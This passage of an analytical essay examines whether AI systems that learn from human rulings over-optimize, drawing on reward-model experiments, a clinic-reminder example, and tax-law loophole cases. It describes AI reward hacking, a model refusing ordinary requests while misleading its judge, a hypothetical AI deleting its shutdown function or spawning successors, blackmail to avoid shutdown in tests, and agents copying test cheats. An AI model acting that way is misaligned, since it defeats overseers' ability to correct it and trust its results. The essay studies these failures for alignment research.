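If both conditions hold, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. This doesn't require a numerical measure of value, or even a complete ranking of possible worlds. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. Its members may never agree on how to weigh quantity against significance, but it is enough that they would all rather stay as they are than publish any number of papers with no significance.

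Charlie Steiner goes further in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, and drops the idea of true values. Steiner argues that nobody can read a person's values directly off their brain or behaviour. An observer has to choose a model of the person first, and several reasonable models may fit equally well. Steiner therefore restates Goodhart's law as "Relative Goodhart", in which one model of what people want diverges from other reasonable models.

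Steiner's example is an AI that uses ten models of someone's taste to choose a meal. Nine of them rate an odd dish 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an AI that goes by the average will choose it over a dish that all ten rate 8. An AI that goes by the lowest rating will choose the second dish. Extension rules that fit the same rulings can disagree in the same way, and an AI that optimizes hard will seek out the cases where one of them gives an absurdly high score. Steiner recommends giving more weight to the pessimistic models and staying where the models broadly agree.

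An AI can also go wrong even when no single verdict is bad. Steiner imagines one that breaks every moral deadlock by picking whichever answer leads to the most paperclips. The email assistant might settle each open case in whichever way makes its user more dependent on it. Each decision could fall within the range that Hart leaves to a judge, but most users would object to the pattern if they noticed it.

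Hart's argument changes what critics have to show. In a settled case, they can show that the extension rule missed the right answer. In an open case, a mismatch with the eventual ruling doesn't prove that the rule failed, because the judges could reasonably have ruled the other way. Critics then need to show that people would reject the result, or the way the AI reached it. That test needs care, because an AI that influences its judges can also influence what they reject.

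### What this means for experiments

Most experimental evidence on over-optimization assumes a fixed target. Gao and colleagues' experiments use a gold reward from a larger model in place of human judgment. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) likewise measures how optimizing an imperfect proxy affects performance on a true objective. These designs suit settled cases, where people know what they want and would rule the same way next week. Rulings on open cases may be less stable.

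Suppose that 70% of the panels that might hear an open case would allow the action. The best forecast is that the panel will allow it, and this will still be wrong 30% of the time. Two panels chosen at random would agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A researcher who treated one panel's rulings as the correct answers would see a large error rate and might blame the extension rule, when much of the error comes from the choice of panel. Chen and Zhang's test of precedents in online forums has a milder version of this problem, since its standard was the moderators' own decisions.

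Steiner notes that a person's answer to some questions depends on the wording or on which arguments they read first. Before measuring divergence from a target, researchers could check whether the target is stable by giving the same cases to several panels and varying the wording and the order of the arguments. If the panels agree, a gold-reward experiment is a fair model of the situation. If they disagree, it would be more informative to show people what the AI did and record whether they reject it.

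The choice of test cases can also make rulings look more stable than they would be in edge cases. Caputo warns that language models may tend to generate examples close to a word's core meaning.

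## The argument that the learned rule becomes a fixed target

The critics' argument about edge cases has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The AI uses its extension rule to score options that nobody has ruled on.
2. The rule stays the same until the next update.
3. The AI searches for options that score highly.
4. The rule's errors are largest far from the rulings, and some of them make bad options look good.
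5. Therefore the search tends to find options that the rule overrates, and a harder search finds options that it overrates by more.

The rule doesn't have to be biased for this to happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this effect "Goodhart's Curse", and the LessWrong article of that name explains it with an auction. If every bidder for a $10 item makes an unbiased guess at its value, the winner probably guessed too high. An agent comparing its own estimates has the same problem. In the article's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are typically off by $2. Five others would each lose $20, but the estimates of those are typically off by $100. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will pick a losing action about nine times in ten. Options far from every ruling are like the second group, because the rulings provide little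 information about them.

### An example with patient reminders

Suppose a clinic's AI chooses how many reminders to send each patient per week. The first few help, but later ones annoy people until they ignore them all, so the true value of *x* reminders is *x* − *x*²/10. Judges have scored only 0, 1 and 2 reminders, and they scored them correctly, at 0, 0.9 and 1.6. The AI fits a straight line through the origin. The least-squares slope is

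(1 × 0.9 + 2 × 1.6) / (1² + 2²) = 4.1 / 5 = 0.82,

so its extension rule is 0.82*x*. On the three cases the judges scored, this is never off by more than 0.08. But the rule always favours more reminders, so the AI sends as many as it can.

| Most reminders the AI can send | Rule's score for that number | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 0 |
| 20 | 16.4 | −20 |

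The true value is highest at five reminders. Up to that point the search helps patients, even though the rule is already wrong.

An AI that chose 0, 1 or 2 at random would average a true value of 0.83, almost exactly what the rule predicts. One that chose any whole number from 0 to 20 at random would average −3.7, which is bad but far better than −20. An AI that searched the whole range with an accurate rule would stop at 5. To reach −20, the AI must both have a wrong rule and follow it to the end of the range.

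The error comes from fitting a straight line to the judges' scores, which were all correct. A curve of the form *ax* + *bx*² would have recovered the true value exactly from the same three scores. The second reminder added less than the first, which suggests a curve, but the developers could easily miss this if the judgments were noisier.

### What the premises need

The argument applies only if the learned rule scores unfamiliar options. Reward models and Case Law Grounding score them unless developers add a cut-off, but Horty's result model leaves some cases undecided, so a search cannot find a high score among those cases.

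Any trained model stays fixed between updates, so the second premise is nearly always true. How much this matters depends on how far the AI can search between updates. If the clinic added one reminder a week and asked judges to score each result, it would see the value falling long before it reached 20 reminders. The premise is false when people judge every option afresh, as in the human version of Case Law Grounding.

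*Goodhart's Curse* points out that training a system step by step towards higher scores is also a search, even if it doesn't involve listing and comparing options, and that it also amplifies upward errors. An AI can search less, for example by settling for a good enough plan or staying close to plans people have already approved. The article treats both as promising, but warns that the search can also exploit any flaw in the definition of "good enough" or "close".

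The premise about errors is the one most likely to fail. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an error that is the same for every option leaves their ranking unchanged. If the clinic's rule were accurate except that it overrated every number of reminders by three points, the AI would still choose five. Leaving out something people value may not matter either. Neth gives an example with two features, *x* and *y*, that can't be negative and can't add up to more than 5. True value is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y* alone. Maximizing the proxy gives *y* = 5 and *x* = 0, which also maximizes true value.

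Purely random errors are less harmful than they sound. Gao and colleagues work out the case in which true scores and errors are independent, both follow a normal distribution, and the errors average zero. Among options with proxy score *s*, the average true score is then

μ + (*s* − μ) × *V* / (*V* + *E*),

where μ is the average true score, *V* is the variance of the true scores and *E* is the variance of the errors. If *V* and *E* are equal, an option that scores 10 points above average is really about 5 points above it. The AI delivers half of what its rule promised, but searching harder still makes things better. Noise of this kind leads to disappointment, not to decline.

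*When is Goodhart catastrophic* extends this to other kinds of independent error. Optimizing the proxy fails when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors aren't vanishingly rare, and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true values. It doesn't fail when the errors are light-tailed. A reviewer of the post objects that independence is implausible, since people worry about proxies because they behave differently in new domains. The reminder example supports the reviewer, because the line's error there grows with every reminder the AI adds beyond two and so isn't noise.

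Developers can also lower the rule's scores for unfamiliar options, to try to make it underrate them rather than overrate them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies this remedy, called pessimism, for best-of-*n* sampling. If the clinic's rule subtracted one point for each reminder beyond two, the AI would choose two. Its patients would get a value of 1.6 instead of the possible 2.5, but never −20. The AI would then depend on the measure of unfamiliarity, which may also have errors.

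Optimizing an imperfect rule doesn't necessarily lower the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, as a proxy is optimized more strongly, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Researchers have to test which of these happens with rules learned from human judgments.

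### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues ran that experiment in 2022. They wanted to know how true quality changes as a system optimizes against a reward model, but measuring this with people would have taken a huge number of judgments. They replaced the people with a "gold" reward model that had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). This model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

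The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the original system, and *R* for the gain in gold reward. Two simple formulas fit the results:

- best-of-*n* sampling: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly further optimization lowers it. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β, which is twice the distance and so four times the KL. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for instance, the reward would peak at 4 nats and the gain would be gone at 16. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, and loses its gain at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to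 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The curves are averages over many questions, and single questions can look quite different. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 drafts, the answer the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 drafts it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and with 30,000 it was one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Most people would surely prefer the sponge, so the gold model isn't a perfect stand-in for them.

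As proxy size increased, the gold reward peaked higher and β shrank smoothly, while for reinforcement learning α barely changed. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

The size of the system being optimized mattered less than critics might expect. A 6-billion-parameter system gained less from optimizing against the proxy than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

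Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in gold reward to answers that have moved away from anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. Random noise can't fully explain the fall, since under the formula above it would leave the gold reward rising. Their explanation matches the critics' premise that errors grow with distance from the rulings, but it is an interpretation they didn't test separately. They also note that their design leaves out the gap between what judges approve and what people want.

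### Rules that nobody stores separately

*Direct alignment* methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, making each preferred answer more likely and each rejected answer less likely, relative to the original model. A developer might hope that the argument doesn't apply to these methods, because without a reward model the AI has no separate score to optimize.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models learned to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged their summaries against reference summaries. As the researchers let the models move further from their starting behaviour, quality rose and then fell. The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted this curve well. Models with loose limits on how far they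 could move often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. They hadn't yet seen any comparison twice, so repetition can't explain the decline. *RePO* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall for a related method on two newer models, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B.

A small example from Rafailov and colleagues shows how such a model can end up far from its data. One prompt has three possible answers. One person prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody judges the third. The best fit to these comparisons makes the first two answers equally likely. A model that gives each of them a 50% chance fits perfectly, but so does one that gives each of them 0.5% and the third answer 99%, because the comparisons don't limit how much probability goes to an answer that nobody has judged.

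Training keeps adjusting the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities to fit the comparisons, and this ratio works as a score. Whether to call this search is debatable, since the training never looks for high-scoring answers to new prompts. The extension rule is then part of the AI's behaviour, and it can still drift into bad answers.

### Results with current models

Two experiments from 2026 test how far the 2022 findings apply to newer models. (A third, by Aouad and colleagues, uses the same gold-and-proxy design to study how the amount of feedback limits the gains from optimization.)

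Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict its 0-to-9 scores for answers. Then they trained three language models to get high scores from the smaller judges. Most of these models eventually got the maximum score from the judge they trained against, but by the end, the gold judge's scores for all of them had fallen badly. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but neither they nor a penalty on KL divergence prevented it.

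Models trained against judges that wrote out their reasoning before scoring kept earning higher scores from the gold judge when the judges' training material included the gold judge's own reasoning. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from the most successful model, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that misled the judge. The rising gold score had hidden this failure, and people had to read the answers to notice it. The same tactic worked on GPT-4.1 in a public benchmark. Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that more capable systems might manipulate a proxy in this way, though theirs were too weak to do it.

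The second experiment, from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), trained judges to pick the better of two stories and used a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. It measured quality with Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players. In one run, a language model's gold rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the 803-rated version's story to the 501-rated version's about 85% of the time. Other runs barely declined, and some of the best were at or near their peak when training ended, so heavy training against a learned judge doesn't always go wrong in the period researchers observe.

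However, runs with higher ratings could still have problems. In one well-rated run, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line, which a judge comparing two stories at a time can easily miss. Steiner's worry about patterns of individually acceptable decisions applies here, and equally to human judges who rule on one case at a time.

Raychev and colleagues also found some evidence that stronger systems exploit a rule sooner, which the 2022 experiment did not find. With a judge that reasons before answering, the gold rating peaked around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter model, around step 320 for a 4-billion one, and near the end of training for smaller ones. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Raychev and colleagues measured progress in training steps and the 2022 experiment used KL.

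### When a classifier becomes a target

Defenders can object that all these systems were trained to score well, whereas an AI that follows precedents only classifies plans as acceptable or not, much as a court decides whether an act was lawful. Once a plan passes, the AI gains nothing if it passes by a wider margin.

This is a good objection to the argument as it stands, because classifying plans doesn't involve searching for them. A yes-or-no version of the clinic's rule, which approves any number of reminders with a score above zero, wrongly approves 20. But if the AI would have sent three anyway, the rule approves three, the true value is 2.1 and the error does no harm. The error can do harm if the AI also has a goal of its own, such as getting patients to open the clinic's app as often as possible. It may then choose 20 because 20 serves that goal and passes. The rule hasn't changed,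 but the AI's search for plans that serve its goal can now lead it to ones that the rule wrongly approves.

A classifier can be very accurate and still fail in this way. Suppose there are 900 good plans and 100 bad ones, and the classifier approves all the good plans and rejects 90 of the bad ones. It is right 99% of the time. If the AI picks an approved plan at random, it has a 10 in 910 chance, or about 1%, of picking a bad one. But if it picks the approved plan that best serves its other goal, and the ten bad plans serve that goal best, it will pick a bad one every time. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes a similar point about reward models, that results depend on how accurate the proxy is among the best answers, not on its overall error.

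Experiments confirm that a judge's accuracy as a classifier is a poor guide to whether it is safe to train against. Liu and colleagues trained a judge that agreed with the gold judge on 90% of comparisons, yet training a model against it still led to severe over-optimization. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason first with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size, but in seven of eight matched pairs the language model reached a higher gold rating when it trained against the judge that answered immediately. One judge with 79.2% accuracy was also a better training target than a later version with 82.3%. A small check with a different judge didn't settle whether the judges that answered immediately led to better stories, so the ranking of the two types is uncertain, but it is much clearer that a test on fixed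 cases can't show how a judge will hold up once a system trains against it.

Training is the most obvious way to turn a classifier into a target. If developers reward an AI whenever its plans pass, each round of training makes passing more likely, either because the plans improve or because they exploit the classifier's mistakes. Developers can also produce this effect without changing the model, by trying out different written instructions for it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt change that raised the match between a system's stated reasons and the desired ones from 23.1% to 80%. The system had picked up the right wording but was no more precise at identifying defects.

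An AI can also target a classifier by choosing plans that will pass it. If a system looks up similar cases, the description of a plan affects which precedents the system finds. An email assistant planning to delete old photos could describe the deletion as "routine storage maintenance" and so retrieve cases in which people approved of clearing out temporary files.

Developers can roughly estimate the pressure on a classifier from how often first drafts pass. If 95% pass and the AI discards the rest, the selection adds only about 0.05 nats of KL divergence, compared with 6.9 nats if only one in a thousand passes. But this estimate works only if the AI writes its drafts without regard to the classifier. An AI that can predict the classifier's verdict may do its searching before it writes anything down, and then nearly every draft will pass even if the pressure is strong.

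## What new rulings correct and what they miss

The clinic's AI sent 20 reminders a week because its rule was wrong about numbers of reminders that no judge had considered. Judges can rule on those numbers once the AI has tried them. Defenders of learning from rulings rely on this *correction loop*, in which the AI acts or asks, people rule on the result, and developers update the extension rule. Before an AI starts work, people have to guess which cases will need a ruling, but in the loop the AI's search picks out the cases, and it tends to pick ones where the rule is too generous. A hard search is therefore good at exposing the rule's mistakes, provided that somebody looks at what it found.

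### The reminder rule after new rulings

Suppose the judges correctly score 20 reminders at −20. No straight line comes close to both this score and the earlier ones of 0, 0.9 and 1.6. If the developers still use a line, its slope changes from 0.82 to about −0.98, and the AI stops sending reminders. Sending none scores 0, which is better than −20, but patients lose the 2.5 that five reminders would have given them. If the developers switch to a curve of the form *ax* + *bx*², the four scores give *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.1, and the AI sends five reminders.

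The ruling on 20 also makes up for small mistakes in the earlier scores. Suppose the judges had scored two reminders at 1.7 instead of 1.6. A curve through the original scores alone would be 0.95*x* − 0.05*x*², which peaks between nine and ten reminders, but nine are really worth only 0.9 and ten are worth nothing. With the ruling on 20 included, the best-fitting curve peaks at about 5.1, so the AI still sends five.

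With the reminders fixed, the AI can raise its score only by changing something else. Suppose it discovers it can also phone patients' relatives, up to ten times a week. No judge has scored a call, so the value the rule gives each call must come from something other than the rulings, perhaps from text in which family support helps people keep appointments. Say the rule adds half a point per call, but the loss of privacy from each call actually harms the patient by a full point.

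| Latest ruling | What the AI then does each week | Rule's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 reminders are worth 0, 0.9 and 1.6 | 20 reminders | 16.4 | −20 |
| 20 reminders are worth −20 | 5 reminders, 10 calls | 7.5 | −7.5 |
| 5 reminders with 10 calls are worth −7.5 | 5 reminders, no calls | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The loop ends well here because only two features matter and one new ruling settles each. The second mistake was smaller than the first only by luck. If each call had subtracted five points, the true value would have been −47.5. If the AI later gains a way to message patients' employers, its rule will again depend on a number that no ruling has tested, and patients will bear the harm until a ruling arrives.

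### Retraining on fresh judgments

Developers have used a loop like this for years. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe an early version at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their reward models became less reliable at higher scores, which they attributed to a shortage of human judgments on answers that scored so well. So they trained the best language model they could, had crowd workers compare its answers, and trained new reward and language models on the old and new comparisons together. They repeated this about once a week. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, credit Bai and colleagues with the first use of the method, although *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, also lists a 2020 project on summarizing text.

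Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter models on about 44,000 comparisons each to check that the gains didn't come just from more data. One set came entirely from early models. The other took a third from early models, a third from best-of-*n* sampling and a third from the loop. Crowd workers clearly preferred answers from the model trained on the mixed set. This is good evidence for the defenders because people judged the answers rather than a gold model, though the test covered only helpfulness.

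The judgments also became harder to predict. The final reward model matched people's choices in 74% of comparisons between early answers, but in 67% of comparisons between answers from the loop. Two good answers are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one, so a model may learn less from each judgment in later rounds.

Another problem came from the question Bai and colleagues asked their crowd workers. Those testing for harm picked the *more* harmful of two answers, so the data showed the models what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request would look like. A bland refusal was enough to avoid harm, and early in the project many of the models gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on more requests for ordinary help, and planned to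 have workers choose the best answer in future. A court could make the same mistake by ruling only on cases where the email assistant should have checked first. The assistant might then learn to check before doing anything.

### Four rounds against a fixed judge

Wolf and colleagues tested whether a correction loop ends over-optimization, delays it or keeps bringing it back in new forms. They used a small, 410-million-parameter language model that answered general instructions. A 7-billion-parameter gold model stood in for human judges. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers used the results to train a reward model with 70 million or 160 million parameters, then optimized the language model against that reward model. They ran nearly every variant eight times with different random seeds.

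Over-optimization shrank over successive rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting behaviour. When the researchers restarted the language model each round, the gold score stayed positive at such distances by the fourth round. Gains levelled off after three rounds for most variants, and all variants still showed a little over-optimization after the fourth.

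Average scores also hid part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distribution of the reward model's scores with that of the gold model's. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the language model's answers had moved well beyond those in the training data, though they diverged fastest in the first round. New judgments made the reward model reliable on a wider range of answers, but the critics' argument still applied outside that range.

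Keeping all the judgments worked better than training on only the newest round or on an equal sample from every round. In the clinic, a rule trained only on the latest rulings, about phone calls, would have lost the evidence that 20 reminders are too many. But much of the benefit may have come from having more data. By the fourth round, a reward model trained on everything had 4,000 comparisons, while the others had 1,000. Reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments needed about 2,000.

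Keeping every judgment is also safer in this experiment than in a court, because the gold model does not change, so a judgment from round one is just as correct in round four. After the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, an AI learning from a precedent base that kept the old decision without marking it as overruled would have learned two incompatible answers.

The researchers also tried combining the reward models from different rounds, for example by averaging their scores or by using the lowest score, which resembles the caution that Steiner recommends. With the smaller reward models, averaging was not significantly better than using only the newest one. With the larger models, both methods did nearly as well as keeping all the data.

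Results depended heavily on which version of the language model each round started from. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice, though it discarded whatever the model had learned in earlier rounds. When training continued from the latest version, the model over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, with its average gold score at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting each round from a blend of earlier versions improved results on average but did not fix the worst runs.

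An AI that has spent months of training on rulings learning to exploit a bad extension rule may therefore keep its habits after the developers replace the rule. An AI that looks up precedents each time it decides has less of this problem, because a new ruling can affect the next case. Darmon and Reed's court would use its opinions both for training and for lookup, so it would matter whether each new model was trained from scratch or from its predecessor.

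The experiment was easier than real life in two respects. Its rulings came from a gold model, which doesn't make the mistakes people make when they are tired or deceived. The task also stayed the same throughout: every round drew its instructions from the same collection, and the language model never gained a new kind of action, as the clinic's AI did when it discovered it could use the telephone. The results are therefore evidence that new rulings can repair a rule within a familiar task, but much weaker evidence about features that no ruling has varied.

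Wolf and colleagues also consider whether such a loop has to settle. A reward model is stable if optimizing against it, collecting new judgments and retraining produces the same model again. A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining will reach a stable model under certain conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model changes the AI's behaviour only a little, which is generally not true when an AI optimizes hard. If the clinic's rule changed its score for a phone call from −0.01 to 0.01, the AI would go from making no calls to making ten. The loop may still settle in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

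### Blocked plans and their close substitutes

Correction is harder when the AI has a goal of its own. One version of the clinic's AI aims to get patients to open an app as often as possible and uses the extension rule only to check its plans. Judges reject 20 reminders. If the developers ban only that number, the AI sends 19, which is worth −17.1. If they ban 19 too, it sends 18. If they learn the true curve and approve any number worth more than zero, the AI still goes to the edge of what the rule permits and sends nine, which is worth 0.9, when five would be worth 2.5.

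Writers on AI risk call this the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem. When people forbid an AI's favourite plan, its next choice is likely to be a close relative with the same fault. The argument has three preconditions:

- The AI is searching for plans that serve a goal, so it still has a reason to want what the forbidden plan would have delivered.
- There are too many close substitutes for people to forbid them all, unlike in the email assistant's world of eight cases.
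- The goal differs from what people want. Otherwise the substitute would be acceptable.

*Patch resistance*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, uses a shutdown button to illustrate the problem. Developers write a shutdown function, and the AI deletes the function because it can achieve more by staying on. When they penalize deletion, the AI writes a program that restarts it after each shutdown. When they penalize running after a shutdown, the AI builds a separate agent to continue its work while it is off.

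A milder version happened in the early 1980s with Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament. The rules required each fleet to keep some of its tonnage away from the fighting as fuel tenders. Eurisko's search led to the idea of using warships as tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with undamaged ones at the rear. The rules allowed this, but players had done it only in desperation. The organizers made the exchange slower for 1982. By Lenat's account, the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new trick was for a damaged ship to sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the rest of the fleet.

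All three preconditions held in the wargame. Eurisko was searching for winning fleets, there were too many possible designs to check, and the organizers wanted an interesting contest as well as a winner. But the organizers could only rewrite the rules. Nobody tried to teach Eurisko what the rules were for, so the episode is evidence about bans more than about learning from rulings.

A ruling can do more than a ban if it changes how the AI scores its options. When the judges' score for 20 reminders turns the clinic's line into a curve, the scores for 19 and 18 fall too. An AI whose only aim is a high score from the rule then has no reason to send 19. The nearest unblocked strategy argument is much weaker for such an AI, because the correction has changed its goal.

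Arbital gives a second reason why corrections may fail even then. If what people want has many independent parts, a simple rule will keep missing some of them. In the article's example, developers reward an AI for making people smile, and the AI proposes pinning people's lips into position. When the developers reward pleasure instead, the AI proposes heroin. When they exclude artificial drugs, it proposes genetic changes that make the body produce its own opiates.

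The article compares this with past attempts by AI researchers to reason about burglar alarms using logical rules that could not represent causes well. An alarm suggests a burglar unless there has just been an earthquake, and there was no end to such exceptions. Causal models later handled them compactly. The clinic's change from a line to a curve is a small success of the same sort, because one ruling was enough once the rule had the right form. According to Arbital, human values probably do not have such a compact form. If that is right, the number of corrections could grow with every new thing an AI can do, and a rule that people had patched until it worked would probably fail again in a much more capable system.

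### Learning the point of a ruling

An AI may learn more from several rulings together than the comparison with patches suggests. A cleaning robot might break a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one, with its owner ruling against it each time. If the robot treats each ruling as a ban on breaking vases of one colour, it could go on to break vases of other colours. If it looks for what the rulings have in common, it may conclude that it shouldn't break any vases, and perhaps that it should take care around glasses too. With enough varied corrections, an AI might be able to work out corrections that nobody has made yet.

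But these rulings, like any others, fit more than one rule. If the owner saw every breakage, the rulings also fit "don't let the owner see a broken vase", and a robot that learned this rule would hide the pieces. A ruling on a hidden breakage would distinguish the two rules, but nobody can make that ruling until someone finds the pieces.

Tax law has a long record of rulings against people who search for loopholes. In 1928, Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell valuable shares that her company owned. If the company had handed them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a second company and had the first one transfer the shares to it. Within a week she dissolved the second company and took the shares, claiming the lighter tax treatment that the law gave corporate reorganizations. Her steps matched the wording of the statute. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the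 Supreme Court ruled against her anyway, because the second company had no business purpose and existed only to pass the shares to her.

Later courts applied the point to very different schemes. In *Knetsch v. United States* (1960), a man had borrowed $4 million from an insurance company to buy its annuity bonds. The insurer charged him more interest on the loan than the bonds earned, but he hoped to deduct that interest from his taxable income. Although the statute allowed deductions for interest, the Supreme Court refused this one because the deal gave him nothing of substance apart from the deduction.

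Tax planners then adapted to the courts' reasoning. Some shelters they sold to large companies in the 1990s came with a stated business purpose and a little real financial risk. Colgate-Palmolive, for example, joined a partnership that produced large paper losses and defended it as a way to manage the company's debt. A federal appeals court rejected most of the losses in 1998, in *ACM Partnership v. Commissioner*. In 2010 Congress wrote a test of economic substance into the tax code and added penalties for failing it.

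Defenders of learning from rulings can point out that the reasoning in *Gregory* covered schemes its judges had never imagined, which a ban on one kind of reorganization would not have done. Critics can reply that planners later designed schemes around the reasoning itself, and that courts were still ruling on the results more than sixty years later. The rulings also never changed the planners' goal of reducing tax. In that respect the planners resemble the AI that wants patients to open its app, though an AI that had absorbed the purpose of the rulings might behave better than the planners did.

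### How far a correction spreads in language models

Darmon and Reed expect a few rulings to guide a model in many cases. They write that research from Meta and Anthropic has shown that training on very few, very good examples lets a model apply moral norms to quite different cases. They don't name the studies in their text, but two that fit the description had more mixed results.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter Meta model on only 1,000 examples. Thirteen of these paired a toxic or malicious request with an answer that refused some or all of it and explained why. The trained model answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely. Of the ten prompts with malicious intent, it answered only six safely, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit.

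Zhou and colleagues suspect that models learn almost everything they know earlier, from huge amounts of text, and that examples like these mainly teach a style of response. If so, 13 examples of refusal can teach a model to refuse many other requests when it already knows which ones most people consider harmful. They would help less with questions on which people have no settled view, and Hart's argument suggests that many edge cases are like that. In a separate test with a smaller model, more varied questions produced better answers, while simply adding more examples might not help. A court that can hear only a few cases would do better to choose different ones than to refine the same point repeatedly.

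The Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), gives stronger evidence for the value of reasons. Some of the company's earlier models had behaved badly in fictional tests, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried several ways to correct one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a temptation much like those in the tests, which reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

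The researchers then tried examples that looked quite different from the tests. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. These examples worked as well as a version of the earlier dataset 28 times as large, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution more closely, the rate of bad behaviour rose to 19%.

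A developer who looked only at the original tests might have thought the two datasets were equally good corrections. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test can remove the symptom and make the underlying fault harder to detect. A new ruling could do the same if developers judged it by repeating the case that prompted it. They would learn more by testing the AI on cases that share the ruling's reason but little else.

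Neither study shows that a handful of human rulings is enough. The advice dataset contains about 3 million tokens (over two million words), which an AI wrote under the researchers' instructions. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating. Reasons may improve the rule a model uses to extend rulings to new cases, but that rule is still under optimization pressure.

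Explaining a ruling during training is different from showing it to an AI at work, as Darmon and Reed's live dataset would. Vaid (2026) tested something close to the second arrangement in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. AI agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They were told not to write code that merely produced the answer the test expected, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated in this way. Others could first read a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether it had been accepted or rejected.

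Nearly every agent that saw an accepted cheat copied it. Fewer copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected, but most still did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each piece of code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record showed agents how to cheat as well as how each cheat was judged. An agent that had failed the faulty test could look up a rejected cheat and find code that would pass.

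The effect of a wrong verdict was also hard to undo. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the agent responsible, 68% still copied it. A warning that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating was more effective, but it worked better before a cheat had been accepted than after. With the warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record gave no verdict on the earlier cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed that the earlier cheat had been accepted.

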